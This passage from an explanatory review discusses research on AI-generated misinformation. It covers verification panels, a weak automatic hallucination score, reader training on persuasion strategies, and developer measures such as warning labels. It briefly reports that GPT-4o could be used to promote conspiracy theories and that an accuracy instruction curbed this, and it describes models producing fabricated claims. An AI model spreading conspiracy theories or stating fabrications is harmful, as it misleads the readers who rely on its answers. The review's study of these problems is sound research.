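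That odd result may come from the choice of subjects. As the table shows, no condition had a true and a false summary on the same subject. With no signal, for example, a true text about quantum computing is compared with false ones about silk and matcha. If people rated any text about quantum computing 1.5 points lower because it sounded stranger, removing that penalty would make the difference +1.00 with no signal and +0.16 with the AI label, which reverses their order. The difference with the panel would still be much larger than either, so the panel's advantage is the most secure of the results.

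The panel was also always right, because the researchers set it by hand to show full verification for every true summary and none for the false ones. This comes close to giving readers the answers. The experiment shows that people will use such a panel and that it can outweigh the impression made by a well-written text, but a real panel would make mistakes.

The experiment also didn't vary the quality of the writing. All the summaries were fluent, so the results can't show that fluency was why people failed to spot the false ones, though some participants mentioned the writing, including one who found the texts "believable and well written".

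### How well the automatic score works

Zhang and colleagues also built a program that could operate such a panel. It splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and calculates

score = (1 − P) × tanh(S / 5),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as S increases. S measures the support found on the web. Each source counts for its reputation (1 for a government site, 0.1 for Reddit) multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's keywords it contains, so a source with half the keywords counts for only an eighth as much. The program adds up the sources for each claim, raises the total to the power of 1.2 and adds the results. To find P, the model answers the same question five times, and P is the share of the ten possible pairs of answers that contradict each other.

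Suppose an answer makes five claims, and a government page fully matches each of them. S is then 5 and tanh(1) is 0.76. If three of the ten pairs contradict each other, the score falls to 0.7 × 0.76 = 0.53. Unsupported claims don't change S, so an answer with five supported claims and five fabricated ones could score as high as one with only the five supported claims.

The researchers tested the program on 200 answers by GPT-4o-mini, 41 of which another model judged to be hallucinations. Given a random pair of one correct answer and one hallucination, the program scored the correct answer higher 53.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.535), compared with 50% for guessing. Web support alone did slightly worse than guessing, at 47%, partly because many websites repeat popular misconceptions. On its own, checking the answers for contradictions did better, at 60%.

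A panel's usefulness depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose readers give any text marked "verified" an 8 and any other text a 4. If the panel is always right, discernment, the gap between the average ratings of true and false texts, is 4 points. If it is right 80% of the time, true texts average 7.2 and false ones 4.8, so discernment is 2.4. At 53.5% accuracy, discernment is 0.28. Readers would also give an 8 to every false text the panel marked "verified", which is more than the false summaries received with no panel.

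### Training readers

Someone has to add labels and displays to each text, but training could also help readers with texts that lack them. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They grouped the strategies into 13 types. Appeals to authority and emotional appeals were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of the claims.

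They then gave some of 749 American adults a briefing on these strategies, with practice examples and a reminder that a claim can use persuasion and still be true. Everyone rated how believable they found 20 claims, from 1 to 7. Seven claims were true, and GPT-4o had written the other 13. The briefing raised discernment by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The increase was 0.42 points for unfamiliar topics and 0.04 for familiar ones. A simple reminder to consider accuracy produced no significant improvement.

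The briefing didn't make people more cynical. The average rating of true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 whichever briefing people received, so any gain came from lower belief in false claims. This is better than the lower general trust that Spearing and colleagues produced, but the evidence for it is weak. The margin of error for unfamiliar topics runs from 0.03 to 0.80, and people reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers. Only 85% of those assigned a strategy briefing finished the experiment, compared with 92% of the others, so those who finished may have been more motivated. Few people seem to have applied the lesson consciously, since they mentioned one of the strategies in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, up from 1.3% without a briefing.

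The briefing helped language models much more. When GPT-4o-mini rated the claims while playing various survey participants, its discernment rose from 0.77 to 2.06. But Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at telling true from false when it was given the strategies without the reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. On claims it had no factual basis for judging, its discernment fell from 0.88 to 0.44, because it rated true claims lower. People might need the reminder too, though the experiment found no clear evidence of this.

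Training may work better when it focuses on a particular subject. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Iles and colleagues in which 854 women read misinformation about breast cancer screening. A message beforehand about five common features of misinformation reduced the effect of what they read on their attitudes and intentions. The review doesn't report whether the women also became more doubtful of accurate advice.

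None of this training taught people to discount how well a text is written. It covered persuasion strategies, and a falsehood in plain, neutral prose might use few of them.

### What developers can change

Lin and Zhang propose adding a second notice to the AI label, saying that nobody has independently verified the information. They did not test it, but a similar warning used by Nahar and colleagues improved discernment. Developers can also instruct a model to stay accurate, which made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Another option is to require users to click a button to check an answer, which made them more skeptical in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

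A chatbot could instead state how uncertain it is about each answer. This would be more informative than a notice under every answer because it could help readers decide which answers to doubt. The two experiments on hedged wording described earlier give the idea some support, but neither studied people asking a chatbot their own questions.

A chatbot would also need a good estimate of its uncertainty. Asking a model the same question several times gives one, but this can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Zhang and colleagues' full program took an average of 17 to 26 seconds per answer, too slow for ordinary conversation. They suggest running it in the background, but readers might then act on an answer before the check is finished. They never showed the program's results to readers.
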